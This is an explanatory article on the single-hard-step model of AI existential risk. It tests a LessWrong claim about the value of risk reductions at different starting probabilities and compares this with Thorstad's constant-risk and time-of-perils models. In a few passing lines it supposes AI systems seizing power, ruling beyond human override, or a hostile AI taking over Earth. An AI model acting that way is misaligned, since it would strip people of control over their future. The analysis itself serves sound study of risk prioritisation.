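# The single-hard-step model of AI existential risk, and what reducing the risk is worth at different starting probabilities

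## What is the single-hard-step model?

The single-hard-step model is a simplified picture of the danger that artificial intelligence (AI) poses to humanity. It treats everything that might go wrong with AI as a single event that humanity must get through to keep its long-term future. The fear is that developers will build AI systems more capable than people and then be unable to control or correct them. Some people who have thought hard about this put the chance of disaster near 1%, and others put it near certainty. A writer on LessWrong, an internet forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk, has used the model to argue that the value of reducing the risk is roughly the same whoever is right, which would be convenient given how much the estimates differ.

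### Catastrophe and starting risk

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had. Extinction is the clearest case. Permanent rule by AI systems that people could never again overrule might also qualify, if it closed off nearly everything good that could have followed. A war that killed a billion people would not qualify if civilisation eventually recovered. "Survival" here means avoiding any existential catastrophe, not just extinction.

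The starting risk, p, is the probability of existential catastrophe from AI before accounting for the action under discussion, such as a research grant, a law or a pause in development. People informally call it "p(doom)" and use the term loosely. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, complains that it can mean, among other things, the chance that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years or within 80 to 200 years. Someone could consistently put the first chance at 2% and the second at 40%. The single-hard-step model has no time variable, so p has to be the probability that the catastrophe ever happens.

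The probability p is also ambiguous because it depends on how much effort to reduce the risk we assume. The pseudonymous LessWrong writer harsimony separates the chance of surviving if nobody does anything about the risk from the chance of surviving if alignment research (work on making AI systems do what their makers intend) continues at its current pace. Suppose the risk is 40% with no such research and 20% with research at today's pace. A funder considering one more grant starts from 20%, while a historian asking what the whole field has been worth starts from 40%. Both are legitimate uses of p, but an argument that switches between them will go wrong.

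### Expected value and the formula

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A ticket that has a one-in-ten chance of paying £100, and otherwise pays nothing, has an expected value of £10. No long record of past cases exists for AI catastrophe, but the probabilities need not come from one. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes the usual approach, in which probabilities express how confident a person is and need only be consistent with one another. So p is a judgement, and two careful people can assign it different values after looking at the same evidence.

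Now apply this to the single step. Humanity fails with probability p and passes with probability 1 − p, the survival probability. Count the future as worth V if humanity passes and 0 if it fails. The expected value of the future is then

(1 − p) × V + p × 0 = (1 − p)V.

If V is 100 units and p is 20%, the future is worth 80 units in expectation. V is the expected value of the whole range of futures that could follow if humanity passes the step, and not all of them would be wonderful.

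Giving failure a value of 0 is mostly a choice of where to start counting, rather than a strong claim about how bad a catastrophe would be. Suppose the future is worth 120 units if humanity passes and 20 if it fails. The value at stake, V, is the difference, 100 units, and the expected value of the future is 20 + (1 − p) × 100. The 20 is the same whatever anyone does, so it doesn't affect comparisons between actions. Cutting p from 60% to 20% adds 40 units with or without it.

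The value assigned to failure does affect statements about multiples, though. With failure at 0, the same cut in risk doubles the value of the future, from 40 units to 80. With failure at 20, the cut raises it from 60 to 100, an increase of only two-thirds. Anyone who claims that an action makes the future "ten times as valuable" is assuming that failure is worth nothing, or close enough to nothing that the difference does not matter.

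### Three ways to measure a reduction

Take an action that lowers the risk from 20% to 10%. There are at least three reasonable ways to describe its size.

The absolute reduction is the fall in risk in percentage points, and here it is 10 points. The relative reduction is that fall as a fraction of the starting risk, and here it is one half.

The remaining measure uses the survival odds, which are the survival probability divided by the risk, (1 − p)/p. At a risk of 20% the odds are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. At 10% they are 9 to 1, so the action has multiplied the odds by 2.25. People who think in odds often take logarithms, so that multiplying the odds by a given factor always adds the same amount. Doubling the odds adds one "bit", so the action adds about 1.17 bits. Adding exactly one bit would have raised the odds to 8 to 1, a risk of about 11.1%.

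All three figures describe the same action, so the choice between them hardly matters at a single starting risk. It matters when comparing actions at different starting risks. A fall from 2% to 1% also halves the risk, but it removes only one percentage point, while the first action removed ten. Whether the two reductions count as the same therefore depends on the measure.

### What the formula takes for granted

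The formula (1 − p)V is short because it leaves a great deal out. Anyone who uses it accepts five assumptions.

1. There is one step. A single number, p, covers everything that could go wrong with AI. If humanity has to get through several separate dangers, each one needs its own probability.

2. There are two outcomes. Humanity keeps the future or loses it, with no category for a future that AI damages badly and permanently but leaves half intact. A user can smuggle such cases in by averaging them into V, at the cost of no longer being able to see them.

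3. The prize does not depend on p. V is the same in a world where the risk is 5% and in one where it is 95%, and an action that lowers the risk leaves V alone. This is convenient and probably false. A world at 95% is likely to have careless developers or hostile governments, and it might make less of its future even if it scraped through. *Formalizing Extinction Risk Reduction vs. Longtermism*, a forum post that uses a similar formula to weigh survival against improving the future, contains the same assumption, and a footnote describes it as "obviously not true but for simplicity".

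4. There is no later risk. Once humanity is through, the future is safe. A milder version allows later dangers to exist, so long as V is already marked down for them and the action under discussion does not alter them. The contrast is with the constant-risk model that the philosopher David Thorstad sets out in a post for Oxford's Uehiro Centre, in which humanity faces the same level of risk in every century. There, surviving this century wins the next century and another round of the same danger.

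5. The person deciding is indifferent to risk. A 1% chance of gaining V counts for exactly as much as a certain gain of V/100.

The fifth and last assumption, indifference to risk, is harder to accept when the numbers are large. In a well-known calculation, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used a deliberately conservative estimate that an existential catastrophe would mean losing the equivalent of 10<sup>16</sup> human lives, nearly all of them in the future. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a critical essay, works through the implications. Cutting the risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or one in a hundred million, would save a hundred million lives in expectation. Someone who is indifferent to risk should therefore value that tiny reduction as highly as the certain rescue of a hundred million people. Many people would choose the certain rescue, and so reject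 either this assumption or the estimate of V.

Bostrom multiplied an absolute reduction in risk by the value at stake, so his result does not depend on whether the risk started at 5% or 50%.

### Where the phrase "hard step" comes from

The phrase comes from an argument about the evolution of intelligent life. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter compared the time humans took to evolve with the lifespan of the Sun. He concluded that our evolution was intrinsically unlikely and that at most one or two of the stages leading to us were truly "hard", as Dan Mills and colleagues recount in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024). In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), Carter raised the number and defined a hard step as a random event that would eventually happen given unlimited time but is improbable in the time available. His example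 is rolling two sixes in a row, which is likely in hundreds of throws but is a hard step in only a dozen, where the chance is about 24%.

In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) applied the argument to the future. He reasoned that since space near us looks dead, something must stop almost all dead matter from giving rise to life that spreads across the universe. He called this obstacle a "filter" and asked how far through it humanity has come. Hanson's *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (1998) calls the difficult transitions in evolution "critical steps". If part of the filter still lies ahead, AI is an obvious candidate for it. The LessWrong Wiki's *Great Filter* lists surviving the creation of AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in every area) among the hard steps humanity may still face.

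In the AI version, "hard" means only that humanity has to pass the step and may well fail it, which leaves out most of what Carter meant by the word. Carter's steps are improbable by definition and can be attempted repeatedly until time runs out. The AI step allows only one attempt, and p can take any value. At a starting risk of 10%, humanity has a 90% chance of passing, so the step would count as easy in Carter's terms.

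The biological argument is disputed. Mills told Reuters, as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Intelligent Life May Be More Likely to Exist on Other Planets*, that "hard steps may not actually exist" in our evolutionary past. If he is right, that matters for the search for life elsewhere, but it doesn't affect the formula (1 − p)V, which uses the biological argument's terminology without relying on its evidence.

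As in Carter's chain, the hard step is one that has to be passed for things to go well. Intelligent life appears in his chain only if evolution completes every step, so the chance of the whole chain is the product of the chances of its steps, and one failure anywhere stops it. Humanity likewise has to pass the AI step to survive, and a single failure is a catastrophe. "Hard" describes the difficulty of surviving, not some unlikely feat that AI must pull off before anyone is in danger. There is more than one way to fail this single step. An AI system might seize power, or a government might use one to entrench itself forever, and p is the combined chance of all such routes, with any overlap counted only once.

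### The claim about 10% and 99%

The AI version of the argument appears in a comment that harsimony left under their own LessWrong post of 14 September 2022, "Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy". A reader had objected that trustworthy estimates of the risk would be worth more to him than billions of dollars for reducing it. In reply, harsimony agreed with another commenter, Dagon, that it is more useful to know how much anyone can *change* p(doom), and gave an example. If AI risk is a single hard step, then going from 10% to 1% and going from 99% to 90% "both increase the expected value of the future by 10X". It would follow that the starting probability does not matter much.

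The claim is a passing remark in a comment thread, and harsimony gave no algebra for it. It is also conditional on AI risk being a single hard step, which harsimony does not argue for. But it is precise enough to check. In the notation used here, the claim is that moving p from 0.10 to 0.01 multiplies (1 − p)V by ten, as does moving it from 0.99 to 0.90.

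## Is the same improvement worth the same from 10% as from 99%?

Reducing the risk from 10% to 1% is worth as much as reducing it from 99% to 90%, as harsimony claimed, but the reason is that both changes remove nine percentage points. Only the change from 99% to 90% makes the future ten times as valuable in expectation, while the change from 10% to 1% makes it 1.1 times as valuable. In general, whether the starting risk matters depends on what someone means by "the same" improvement.

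### What each kind of reduction is worth

An action is worth the expected value of the future with it minus the expected value without it. In the single-hard-step model the expected value is (1 − p)V, so we calculate this with the new risk and subtract its value at the original risk.

Take an absolute reduction. An action lowers the risk by d, from p to p − d, and its value is

(1 − p + d)V − (1 − p)V = dV.

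Reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.01V whether the risk falls from 99% to 98% or from 2% to 1%, because the starting risk cancels out. The starting risk does limit how much can be gained in total. Eliminating the risk entirely is worth 0.01V if it starts at 1% and 0.99V if it starts at 99%.

A relative reduction works differently. Cutting the risk by a fraction f takes it from p to (1 − f)p, which removes fp of risk. Its value is therefore

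fpV,

which grows in proportion to the starting risk. Halving the risk is worth 0.495V from 99%, 0.05V from 10% and 0.005V from 1%. A funder who knows only that a programme would halve the risk cannot say what the programme is worth without also estimating p, and the answer varies 99-fold between a starting risk of 1% and one of 99%.

This result is specific to the single-step model. In the constant-risk model that Thorstad (2022) examines in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, halving this century's risk is worth the same at every starting level. Thorstad also considers the objection that a fall from 2% to 1% is more fairly compared with a fall from 20% to 19% than with one from 20% to 10%. The objection has some merit in the single-step model, where the falls from 2% to 1% and from 20% to 19% are each worth 0.01V, while the fall from 20% to 10% is worth 0.1V.

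Finally, an action might multiply the probability of survival by some factor k, as making a separate danger less likely would. Survival goes from 1 − p to k(1 − p), and the action is worth

(k − 1)(1 − p)V.

Multiplying the survival probability by a fixed factor k is worth less when the starting risk is higher, because there is less survival probability to multiply. If V is the value of survival, raising the survival probability by a tenth (k = 1.1) is worth 0.09V from a starting risk of 10%, 0.05V from 50% and only 0.001V from 99%. The survival probability can't exceed 1, so k can't exceed 1/(1 − p), where p is the starting risk. At a starting risk of 10%, k can be at most about 1.11, and a tenfold increase is possible only if the starting risk is at least 90%.

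That last fact refutes half of harsimony's claim. If humanity already has a 90% chance of reaching a future, even eliminating the risk cannot make that future ten times as valuable in expectation.

### The two changes side by side

| | From 10% to 1% | From 99% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value before | 0.90V | 0.01V |
| Expected value after | 0.99V | 0.10V |
| Gain | 0.09V | 0.09V |
| Expected value after ÷ before | 1.1 | 10 |
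| Fall in the probability of failure | tenfold (a 90% cut) | about 9% |
| Survival odds before | 9 to 1 | 1 to 99 |
| Survival odds after | 99 to 1 | 1 to 9 |
| Odds after ÷ before | 11 | 11 |

A factor of ten appears in both columns, but it measures different things. Reducing the risk from 10% to 1% cuts the probability of failure tenfold, while reducing it from 99% to 90% raises the probability of survival tenfold. The most likely explanation of the slip is that harsimony counted failures in one case and survivals in the other.

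Medical statisticians have long worried about this. Huitfeldt (2022), in *Mindel C. Sheps*, revives a 1958 paper in which Sheps, a Canadian physician and biostatistician, asked whether to count the living or the dead. She pointed out that the benefit of a life-saving treatment can mean the absolute increase in survivors, the percentage increase in survivors or the percentage decrease in deaths, and that the three often differ greatly in size.

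Her point applies here too. If a disease kills 10 of every 100 patients and a drug cuts the deaths to 1, the number of survivors rises by 10% and the number of deaths falls by 90%. If another disease kills 99 of every 100 and a drug cuts the deaths to 90, the number of survivors rises by 900% and the number of deaths falls by about 9%. Either drug can look impressive or weak depending on which percentage is reported. But both save nine people in every hundred, so a hospital that could give only one of them, to equal numbers of patients, would have no reason based on lives saved to prefer either.

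For beneficial treatments, Sheps preferred to count deaths, because such treatments act on people who would otherwise die. Huitfeldt defends this choice by arguing that the relative reduction in bad outcomes can stay the same between populations. Suppose a vaccine always works against some strains of a virus and never against the others. If the mix of strains is the same everywhere, the vaccine prevents the same fraction of cases in a badly hit town as in a lightly hit one, so the relative reduction measured in one town is the right figure to apply to the other.

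Similarly, some AI safety technique might prevent a fixed fraction of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen, however likely they are. That would be a reason to expect equal relative cuts in risk, but not to think them equally valuable. A vaccine that prevents half of all cases spares 50 people per thousand where 100 would have fallen ill, but only 5 where 10 would have. Under the Cochrane Handbook and the GRADE guidelines, both of which Huitfeldt cites, doctors combine the relative risk with the patient's own baseline risk, which is the step from f to fp.

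This step is easy to forget because relative figures are persuasive. *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool* summarises research in which both laypeople and healthcare professionals found a benefit larger and more convincing when it was stated as a relative reduction rather than an absolute one. A project that cuts the risk from 10% to 1% can be described as cutting it tenfold or by nine points, and the tenfold description will probably raise more money.

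The next table shows how much the answer depends on the measure. For each measure, it gives the improvement from 99% that is the "same" as going from 10% to 1%.

| What stays the same | Equivalent change from 99% | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Nine percentage points | 99% to 90% | 0.09V |
| Risk divided by ten | 99% to 9.9% | 0.891V |
| Survival multiplied by 1.1 | 99% to 98.9% | 0.001V |
| Survival odds multiplied by 11 | 99% to 90% | 0.09V |

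The values differ by a factor of almost 900. Someone who believes in tenfold cuts in risk should think a pessimist has far more to gain than an optimist, and someone who believes in fixed percentage gains in survival should think the reverse.

harsimony's post, *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, argues that finding out where the risk lies between 1% and 99% would not change priorities much. The algebra supports a narrower claim. If a funder already knows how many percentage points each project would remove, they don't also need the starting risk to work out what the projects are worth. A commenter on the post came close to this in saying that the value of working on a risk depends on how much of it one can change. But people rarely know the number of points in advance. If they estimate it by guessing a fraction ("this might remove a tenth of the risk"),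 they need the starting risk to convert that fraction into points.

### Why differences decide, and when a ratio helps

An expected-value maximiser, meaning someone who always picks the option with the highest expected value, has two reasons not to give more weight to the change from 99% to 90%, even though it multiplies value by ten rather than 1.1.

Ratios of value depend on where the scale starts, and a person's choices don't determine where that is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok must be at 0.75, and if Amsterdam is at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok must be at 4. Both scales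 describe the person's preferences equally well.

On the scale from 0 to 1, Cardiff is a third better than Bangkok, but on the scale from 1 to 5 it is a quarter better. The difference between these figures comes from the choice of scale, not from the traveller's preferences. On both scales, though, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times as large as the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* point out that ratios of the values themselves make sense only with a further assumption, for example that some option is the natural zero point.

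The "tenfold" in the table depends on such an assumption, since the model counts failure as worth nothing. If V is 100 units and failure is instead worth −1, reducing the risk from 99% to 90% raises the expected value from 0 to 9, and the ratio is undefined because it would require dividing by zero. The gain is still nine units, the same as for a reduction from 10% to 1%, whatever value failure is given.

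The other reason would apply even if everyone agreed on the zero. Suppose a funder thinks it equally likely that the starting risk is 10% or 99%, and can pay for one of two projects. Project A works only if the risk is 10%, and would lower it to 1%. Project B works only if the risk is 99%, and would lower it to 95%. Where project B works, it makes the future five times as valuable, while project A manages only 1.1 times. Now work out humanity's overall chance of survival:

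- With neither project: half of 90% plus half of 1%, which is 45.5%.
- With project A: half of 99% plus half of 1%, which is 50%.
- With project B: half of 90% plus half of 5%, which is 47.5%.

Project A is clearly better, but a funder who went by the ratios would pick project B. If project B could reduce the risk from 99% to 90%, the two would tie at 50%. This is the part of harsimony's claim that is true, and it matters most when a funder doesn't know which estimate of the risk is right.

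Ratios are still useful for comparing options that start from the same risk. Dividing all the results by the same number doesn't change their order, so we can rank a project that would triple our chances above one that would double them. Ratios between gains also work, because a gain is already a difference. Halving the risk from 99% is worth 9.9 times as much as halving it from 10%, whatever value we assign to failure.

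The ratio in the table does show how much a reduction in risk raises the value of work on making the future better if humanity survives, as opposed to work on survival itself. Suppose someone can add one unit to the value of a surviving future. Their work is worth 0.01 units in expectation when the risk is 99% and 0.10 units when it is 90%, ten times as much. Reducing the risk from 10% to 1% would make their work only 1.1 times as valuable. The tenfold increase is in the value of their work, not in the benefit of reducing the risk.

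### If the claim was about survival odds

A more charitable reading of the comment would replace "expected value of the future" with "survival odds". The odds rise elevenfold in both cases, or by about 3.5 bits, which is close enough to "10X" for a passing remark. This reading is plausible on LessWrong, where the post *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* attributes to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky the view that we should maximise the log-odds of humanity's survival.

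This rescues the symmetry of the claim, since one multiplier now fits both changes. It does not rescue the conclusion that the starting risk hardly matters, because equal improvements in the odds are not equally valuable in general. Multiplying the odds by m is worth

(m − 1)p(1 − p)V ÷ [1 + (m − 1)(1 − p)].

The factor p(1 − p) in the numerator is small when the risk is close to 0 or 1, so a given improvement in the odds is worth most when the starting risk is in between. An elevenfold improvement is worth 0.009V from a starting risk of 1%, 0.09V from 10%, and 0.42V from 50%. The value peaks at 0.54V, from a starting risk of about 77%, and falls back to 0.09V by 99%.

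Both changes are worth 0.09V because harsimony happened to pick mirror images. One raises the chance of survival from 90% to 99%, and the other lowers the chance of failure from 99% to 90%. Any such pair changes the risk by the same number of percentage points and the odds by the same factor. If the comment had compared a cut from 10% to 1% with one from 50% to 8.3%, the odds of survival would still have risen elevenfold in both cases, but the cut from 50% would have been worth more than four times as much.

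Odds may still be a good way to measure progress on a problem, if a given amount of work tends to multiply them by the same factor wherever they start, but they are a poor thing to maximise. Suppose one plan gives humanity a fixed 15% chance of survival. Another depends on a coin toss, with a 50% chance of survival on heads and 1% on tails, so the overall chance is 25.5%. The coin-toss plan has the same average log-odds as a fixed 9% chance. Someone who maximised average log-odds would therefore choose the first plan, and give up more than ten percentage points of humanity's chance of surviving.

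## When is halving the risk worth the same at every starting level?

Halving the risk this century is worth the same from 20% as from 2% if humanity faces the original risk again in every later century. Halving a higher risk removes more danger, but a higher risk also leaves a shorter future to protect, and the two effects cancel. The single-hard-step model has only the first effect, because humanity is safe once it has passed the step.

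### The constant-risk model

Thorstad based his 2022 paper on a model by the philosopher Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. He published a developed version of the paper, *High risk, low reward*, in *Philosophy and Public Affairs* in 2023. The model assumes that each century humanity survives is worth the same amount, v, that the probability of extinction per century, r, stays the same forever, and that nothing of value comes after extinction.

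Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, survives both this century and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. Each century survived adds v, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth four centuries. At 2% it is worth 49 centuries, and at 0.1% it is worth 999.

In the single-step model, p is the probability that an AI catastrophe ever happens, whereas r in this formula is the probability of extinction from any cause within one century. Any r above zero makes extinction certain eventually if it never changes. Someone who says "the risk is 20%" could mean either p or r. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, counts it as a mistake to use cumulative risk when the risk in each period is what matters.

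### Why the starting risk cancels out

Suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves all later risks unchanged. We can work out its value in three steps.

1. If humanity gets through this century, it has gained v, and the centuries after that are worth v(1 − r)/r in expectation. Together these come to v/r.
2. Without the action, humanity gets through with probability 1 − r. With it, the probability is 1 − (1 − f)r, which is higher by fr.
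3. The action is therefore worth fr × v/r = fv.

The r has gone. The table shows how this happens for two halvings.

| | From 20% to 10% | From 2% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points removed | 10 | 1 |
| Value of the future if humanity survives this century | 5v | 50v |
| Gain | 0.5v | 0.5v |

Halving the risk is worth the same at every starting level only when the value of surviving is inversely proportional to the risk. In both models, a relative cut is worth the fraction of risk removed, times the risk, times the value of surviving. In the single-step model this is fpV. In the constant-risk model the value of surviving is v/r, so the risk cancels and the cut is worth fv.

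This counts against harsimony's comparison. In the constant-risk model, reducing the risk from 10% to 1% is worth 0.9v, and reducing it from 99% to 90% is worth about 0.09v. Both reductions remove nine percentage points, but the survivors in the first case can expect a future about ten times as long.

The result also means that even eliminating this century's risk is worth no more than v, one extra century in expectation, because f can't exceed 1. Thorstad is arguing against the claim that the best ways of reducing existential risk have astronomical value. His example is an action that cuts this century's risk by one trillionth. In the constant-risk model, that action is worth at most a trillionth of a century, even if the future is worth trillions of centuries, and lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

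Thorstad uses "existential risk pessimism" for the view that this century's risk is very high, say 20%. In the constant-risk model, pessimism makes no difference to the case for reducing the risk, and in most of the variants that Thorstad tries next, it weakens the case. *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (Vanderbilt University, 2023) notes that people often assume pessimism strengthens the case.

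### What happens when the assumptions change

The simplest variant is an absolute cut. Removing d percentage points from this century's risk is worth d times the prize, or dv/r. One point is worth 0.05v when the risk starts at 20% and 0.5v when it starts at 2%. A point is therefore worth more when the starting risk is lower, unlike in the single-step model, where it is worth the same at every starting risk.

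In another variant, later centuries are worth more than this one because they have more people or because people live better. Thorstad considers growth in which the Nth century from now is worth N times v (linear), N² times v (quadratic) or N³ times v (cubic). Cubic growth might describe a civilisation that spread through space in all directions at a steady speed. The table gives his formulas and the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

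| Growth in value | Formula | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | fv | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | fv/r | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic | fv(2 − r)/r² | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 million v |
| Cubic | fv(r² − 6r + 6)/r³ | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v | 75 billion v |

Halving the risk is worth the same at every starting level if value stays constant over time, but not if it grows. Growth makes the reduction worth more at every starting level, and far more when the starting risk is low, because only a long-lived civilisation reaches the most valuable centuries. With quadratic growth, the same relative cut is worth about 10,000 times as much at a starting risk of 0.2% as at 20%.

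The model can fail if value grows exponentially. If value rose by 25% or more each century, the expected value of the future would be infinite even at a risk of 20% per century. Thorstad thinks such growth can't last. He calculates that if income per person kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would pass $10<sup>100</sup> within 110 centuries.

What if the action lasts? Removing all the risk for the next N centuries is worth only Nv, so an institution that kept humanity perfectly safe for 300 years would be worth three centuries. An action that cuts the risk by a fraction f in every century for ever is worth

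f/(1 − f) × v/r.

Permanently halving the risk is worth 5v if it starts at 20% and 50v if it starts at 2%. For a starting risk of 20%, Thorstad values a permanent cut of a tenth at five-ninths of v and a permanent cut of nine-tenths at 45v. These gains are modest, given that nobody knows how to reduce the risk permanently.

A LessWrong post reaches a similar conclusion about permanent cuts with the formula V/(1 − rγ). The letters have different meanings there: V is the value of one century, γ is the chance of surviving a century, and r is the factor by which an action multiplies that chance. The post compares two worlds, one with a 99% chance of surviving each century and one with a 98% chance, and removes a nuclear risk of half a percentage point from both. The safer world's expected future rises from 100 centuries to 200. For the other world, the post gives a rise from 16 centuries to 66.7,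 but the starting figure should be 50, since 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50.

The slip matters because, if the more dangerous world's future started at 16 centuries, it would more than quadruple, and the post would be wrong to conclude that the safer world gains more in both absolute and relative terms. With the correct starting figure of 50 centuries, the conclusion holds. The safer world gains 100 centuries, which doubles its future, while the more dangerous world gains about 17, which lengthens its future by a third.

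Permanent cuts therefore have increasing returns. If the risk starts at 2% per century and falls by half a percentage point at a time, the first cut is worth about 17 centuries, the second 33, and the third 100. A funder who believed this and had begun reducing the risk would want to eliminate it.

### The time of perils

The remaining variant drops the assumption that the risk stays constant. According to the time of perils hypothesis, which people often trace to the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity has become powerful enough to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to manage that power. If humanity survives the learning period, the risk falls to a low level.

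Let the dangerous period last N centuries, including this one, with a risk of r in each. Afterwards the risk falls to a much lower level, and the future from then on is worth V<sub>safe</sub>. Thorstad shows that cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)<sup>N</sup>] + f·r(1 − r)<sup>N − 1</sup>·V<sub>safe</sub>.

The first term is the extra value gained during the dangerous period, and it can't exceed v. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety, multiplied by what safety is worth. If the safe future is long, nearly all the value is in this second term.

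The factor r(1 − r)<sup>N − 1</sup> is the product of two probabilities. An action this century secures the safe future only if humanity would otherwise have failed this century, which has probability r, and then survives the other N − 1 dangerous centuries unaided, which has probability (1 − r)<sup>N − 1</sup>. A higher risk per century makes the action more likely to be needed, but it also makes humanity less likely to survive the later centuries.

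When N is 1, no other dangerous centuries remain, so the first term becomes frv and the second becomes frV<sub>safe</sub>. The total is fr(v + V<sub>safe</sub>), which is the single-step result, fpV, with the value of the present century included in V. As N grows without limit, the first term approaches fv and the second vanishes, which gives the constant-risk result. The two models are therefore extreme cases of one formula, and they differ in the assumption about how long today's level of risk will last if humanity survives this century.

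A relative cut in risk is worth most when the starting risk is intermediate. The second term peaks at r = 1/N, which is 50% if the danger lasts two centuries, 20% if it lasts five and 10% if it lasts ten. The next table shows the value of halving this century's risk as a share of V<sub>safe</sub>, leaving out the small first term.

| Starting risk per century | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
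| 2% | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| 20% | 0.100 | 0.080 | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.016 | 0.0005 |
| 90% | 0.450 | 0.045 | 0.00005 | almost 0 |

When the risk is 2% per century, how long the danger lasts hardly matters, because humanity would probably survive ten such centuries anyway. At 90% it matters a great deal. Someone who expects one century at that risk has more to gain from halving it than anyone else in the table, while someone who expects five has almost nothing to gain. The value of halving the risk therefore depends on both a person's p(doom) and whether they expect the danger to end.

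Thorstad illustrates the difference with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend and a long, happy life follows, it makes sense to spend heavily on staying alive. If the danger lasts for a year, survival is so unlikely that the person would do better to enjoy the time left.

The level of risk after the dangerous period matters as well. Take a risk of 20% now and a cut of one-tenth this century. If the later risk is 0.01% per century, Thorstad's figures are 160v for a two-century danger, 82v for five centuries, 26.9v for ten and 3v for twenty. His formula gives 200v for a danger that ends with this century. If the later risk is 1%, the two-century figure drops from 160v to 1.6v. (The text of *High risk, low reward* gives 160 centuries for a later risk of 0.1%, but the formula and the paper's own table give 16.)

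Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, rebuilt the model using years instead of centuries. In one example, the universe ends after 10,000 years. The risk is about 0.22% a year for the first century, which adds up to roughly a one-in-five chance of extinction, and 0.01% a year after that. Halving the risk for five years is then worth 28.6 times the value of the present year, compared with about 2.5 times under a constant risk. Rethink Priorities also allows for several dangerous periods separated by calmer ones, and treats the time of perils as the special case with only one dangerous period.

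### Thorstad's case against a short dangerous period

Pessimists need the period of danger to be short and the risk after it to be very low, and Thorstad doubts that they can defend both claims. They usually think that risk is high because new technology is so destructive. But later technology will be even more powerful, so the same reasoning would suggest that the risk will rise. To expect it to fall, they need a reason to think that humanity will soon become much better at managing what it invents, and Thorstad examines three possible reasons.

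One possibility is that humanity will grow wiser, as Sagan and Ord both hoped. Ord describes civilisation as an adolescent that could acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad thinks the idea lacks detail, and estimates how much unity could help. If the government of a country with 5% of the world's people began to care about everyone instead of only its own citizens, its reasons to prevent extinction would grow twentyfold. For China and India, which each have more than 15%, the increase would be less than sevenfold. Even a twentyfold change is much smaller than the pessimist needs. Voters might also reject a government that was much more patient than they are.

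Another reason comes from economics. Leopold Aschenbrenner modelled a society that divides its workers between making consumer goods, which raises the risk, and producing safety, which lowers it. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so moving workers into safety becomes more worthwhile. In the model, risk rises at first and then falls towards zero. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and some have proposed one for pollution.

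Thorstad counts this among the best arguments for a time of perils, but he has two main objections. First, the dangers that worry pessimists most, such as engineered diseases and AI, come from technology rather than consumption, so Aschenbrenner's proofs don't automatically apply to them. Safety research can even add to the danger. Ord, for example, opposes research on deflecting asteroids because people could use the same technique to steer one towards Earth. Second, Aschenbrenner's result holds for a society that divides its resources in the best possible way. Real countries would rather let others pay to prevent extinction, and pessimists themselves complain that the world spends far too little on it.

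The last reason is that humanity will settle other planets, so that no single disaster can reach everyone. This would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts all natural risks over the next century at about 1 in 10,000 and the total existential risk at 1 in 6, so eliminating natural risks would barely change the total. A hostile AI that had taken over Earth could probably reach Mars too. Settlements many light years apart would be harder to destroy, but humanity won't have those for millennia.

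These objections make a short dangerous period look less likely, though they don't show that it is impossible. They also don't address the argument that AI might itself end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. Thorstad sets this argument aside in a footnote to *High risk, low reward*. According to a summary of his 2022 forum post, he likewise rejects only those arguments for the time of perils that "do not appeal to AI". Anyone who accepts the single-hard-step model because they think AI will either destroy humanity or make it safe is relying on the argument he set aside.

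### Why a constant risk is hard to believe

Thorstad's critics mostly attack the alternative assumption that the risk never falls. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, starts from the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, which assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. That gives humanity about a 90% chance of surviving a century, which seems reasonable. But if the rate never changes, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is less than 1 in 22,000, which seems far too low, since nobody meant the assumption to predict near-certain extinction.

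But nobody knows the rate. The same reply cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. Suppose we give equal weight to 0.1% and 0.01% a year. To find humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years, we should average its chances of survival at the two rates. It has almost no chance at the higher rate and a 37% chance at the lower one, so its overall chance is about 18%. Averaging the rates instead would give 0.055% a year and a chance of only 0.4%, which is far too low.

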